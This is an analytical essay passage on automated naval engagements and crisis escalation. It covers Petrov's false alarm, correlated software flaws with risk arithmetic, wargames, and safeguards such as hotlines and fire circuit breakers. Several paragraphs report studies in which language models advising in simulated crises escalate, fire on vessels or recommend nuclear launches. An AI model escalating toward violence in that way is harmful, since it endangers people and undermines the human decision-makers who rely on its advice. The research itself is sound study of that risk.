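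Most of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm came from outside the satellite data. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in such a tense year, that a real one would involve hundreds of missiles instead of five, and that the new warning system was unreliable. His distrust of the system fits the evidence that people check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right. A present-day AI system could reason the same way he did, as long as its designers let it question its own sensors.

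Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks they exaggerate, because the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command and Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised it as false anyway. According to Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), there were at least three levels of assessment above Petrov. Even if all of them had failed, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. The leadership would at most have responded to an alarm alone by sending a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order.

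The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its weapons to survive. Podvig cites a document based on the assumption that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, and that those could still destroy 80 targets. Petrov deserves his reputation for good judgement, but the procedure meant that peace did not depend on him alone. Waiting is riskier for a single warship because the first missile may sink it.

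Podvig also describes an incident from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. One centre obeyed, and the others realised that the order was a mistake. If copies of a single program had been running every centre, with the same order and the same information, either all the centres would have gone on alert or none would.

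### Small risks and many encounters

Suppose that a navy's ships meet 100 foreign contacts a day, and that each encounter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a false engagement. That makes 36,500 encounters a year. The chance of getting through all of them without a false engagement is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 36,500 times, or about 69%, so the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99999<sup>36,500</sup> ≈ 31%.

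Over ten years, the chance rises to about 97%. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the navy would need an error rate of about one in 3.6 million. Cutting the error rate tenfold would not lower the chance if the navy responded by sending out ten times as many patrols.

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Encounters in a crisis are not independent, whether people or machines judge the threat, because a crisis puts every crew on edge at once. Identical software can also cause the same error in many encounters. Paul Scharre points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that a flaw in one system is likely to exist in every copy. His examples include eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose computers all shut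 down when they crossed the international date line because testers had not considered it.

A flaw might appear only under some rare condition, such as an unusual kind of radio interference, that affects the whole fleet on one day in 5,000. If one encounter in 20 ends in a false engagement on those days and none does on other days, the average error rate is still 1 in 100,000.

| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
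|---|---|---|
| Average number of false engagements a year | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 31% | 7% |
| Number on a day when any happen | Nearly always 1 | About 5 |

With the shared flaw, the navy is more likely to go a year without a mistaken shot. But a foreign government may accept that one shot was an accident, whereas five shots by different ships on the same day look as if they were ordered. The navy might also be unaware of the danger, since years of tests could never include the rare condition and so suggest an error rate of zero.

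Most false engagements do not start wars. If one in 50 led to serious fighting (an invented figure), the annual risk of serious fighting in the first column would be about 0.7%. Several pairs of rival navies may be running the same risk, so the combined risk could be higher than the level a single navy might find tolerable.

### War games with machines

Some strategists fear a "flash war" that machines on both sides would start and widen before people could react. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that researchers have hardly tested this fear. Real examples are lacking, so most of the evidence comes from games.

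The American research institute RAND ran a wargame in which people commanded forces with autonomous systems. Its report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), says that the systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This is worrying because it means switching on automatic fire just when tension is highest. A single exploratory game can show that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they would happen.

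Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) suggests that machines could escalate a conflict by misreading a country's signals. If a country slows its operations to show restraint, a machine programmed to exploit every opening could respond by attacking. A machine could also classify forces moved forward to show resolve as preparation for an imminent attack. People misread such signals too, but they can ask each other what a signal means.

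The other experiments concern language models that choose a strategy rather than label contacts. They bear on the last step in the sequence, when a government decides how to respond. In the most useful one, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where an aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and planned what to do next. Three OpenAI models played the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up.

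GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Telling GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it fire at Chinese vessels more often. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change any model's choices. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

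The results for the human experts are less dated. Some teams heard that the AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was not. This had no statistically significant effect on their choices, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a small one. After the accident, teams that had acted aggressively in the first move did so again 94% of the time, and teams that had first tried to calm the situation acted aggressively 65% of the time. So people who know that their own side has killed by mistake may still escalate. The game did not test how the victims' side would react, which matters at least as much.

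Studies differ on how readily language models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which language models ran eight simulated countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 days. All five models tested tended to escalate. But in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute at first avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations.

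*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages, in a game where launching a nuclear weapon was always the winning move. A model that launches may therefore simply be playing the game well. But if its answer changes with the language, a government should hesitate to rely on its advice.

### How automation might calm a crisis

Uncrewed patrols put fewer lives at risk, which could make both sides more patient. An uncrewed boat can hold fire, as Arkin argued, and its loss leaves no dead sailors to avenge. The Global Hawk incident supports this. Trump said he cancelled the strike because it might have killed 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

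Yet the absence of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to shoot. Hajizadeh said at the time that his forces had spared an American plane nearby because there were people in it. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that replacing soldiers with machines makes war politically easier to wage. Uncrewed patrols may therefore lead to more incidents but make each one less dangerous, and it is hard to say whether the overall risk of wider conflict would rise or fall.

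Consistent rules might also help prevent escalation. If every ship in a fleet responds to the same approach in the same way, foreign captains can learn how close they may come, which they can't do when the response depends on each officer's temperament. But navies keep their thresholds secret so that attackers can't stay just below them, and this secrecy makes it harder for foreign captains to know what distance is safe. A navy could compromise by announcing a warning distance while keeping the details of its software secret.

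Responding too slowly to a real attack can also widen a war. If the crew of USS Stark had stopped the Iraqi missiles, the United States would have had less reason to be angry. This is a strong argument for automatic defence against missiles, because shooting down a missile kills nobody. It is a much weaker argument for firing automatically at the aircraft or ship that launched the missile, because a mistake there creates the sort of grievance that spreads a conflict.

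### Hotlines, agreements at sea and limits on automatic fire

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets a government say that a shot was a mistake before the other side retaliates. It is useless during the 43 seconds before a launch, and it works only if somebody answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In January 2020 the United States and Iran had no direct line and passed messages through Swiss diplomats.

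Agreements on conduct at sea work earlier, by making harmless contacts look less like attackers. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred American and Soviet ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Their navies also met regularly to review complaints. A voluntary code that Pacific navies adopted in 2014 discourages aiming fire-control radar at other ships. Such rules would help software as much as people, as long as uncrewed vessels follow them too.

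Warnings about flights and launches have to reach the people or programs that label them. In January 1995 Norway announced the launch of a research rocket in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the Russian radar operators, whose system raised an alarm. Flight 752's clearance may also have failed to reach the air defence crew. The simple, inexpensive remedy is to send flight plans and launch notices directly to the crews and programs that need them, and to test the connection.

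Governments have done less about autonomous systems in particular. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended talks with Russia and China about AI and crisis stability, and joint promises that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed that principle in November 2024, but it does not cover conventional weapons, such as a gun on a patrol boat. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a one-day workshop on preventing accidents between uncrewed systems. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it.

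A navy can limit its own automatic fire without waiting for a treaty. Scharre argues that the damage from a faulty weapon depends on how much it can hit before somebody corrects it, which in turn depends on its range, its ammunition and how long it operates alone. An American HARM missile, which homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a drone that hunts for radars by itself, can search for more than two and a half hours, so the same recognition error gives it many more chances to hit the wrong target.

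The most promising limit for a fleet with identical software may be a circuit breaker like those on stock exchanges. After the first automatic shot at anything that could have people aboard, every ship would switch to human approval until someone had checked what the shot hit. On the bad day in the earlier example, this would probably prevent most of the other four false engagements. But an enemy could send a decoy to trip the breaker and attack while the crews were checking, so the fleet would have to keep its automatic missile defence on.
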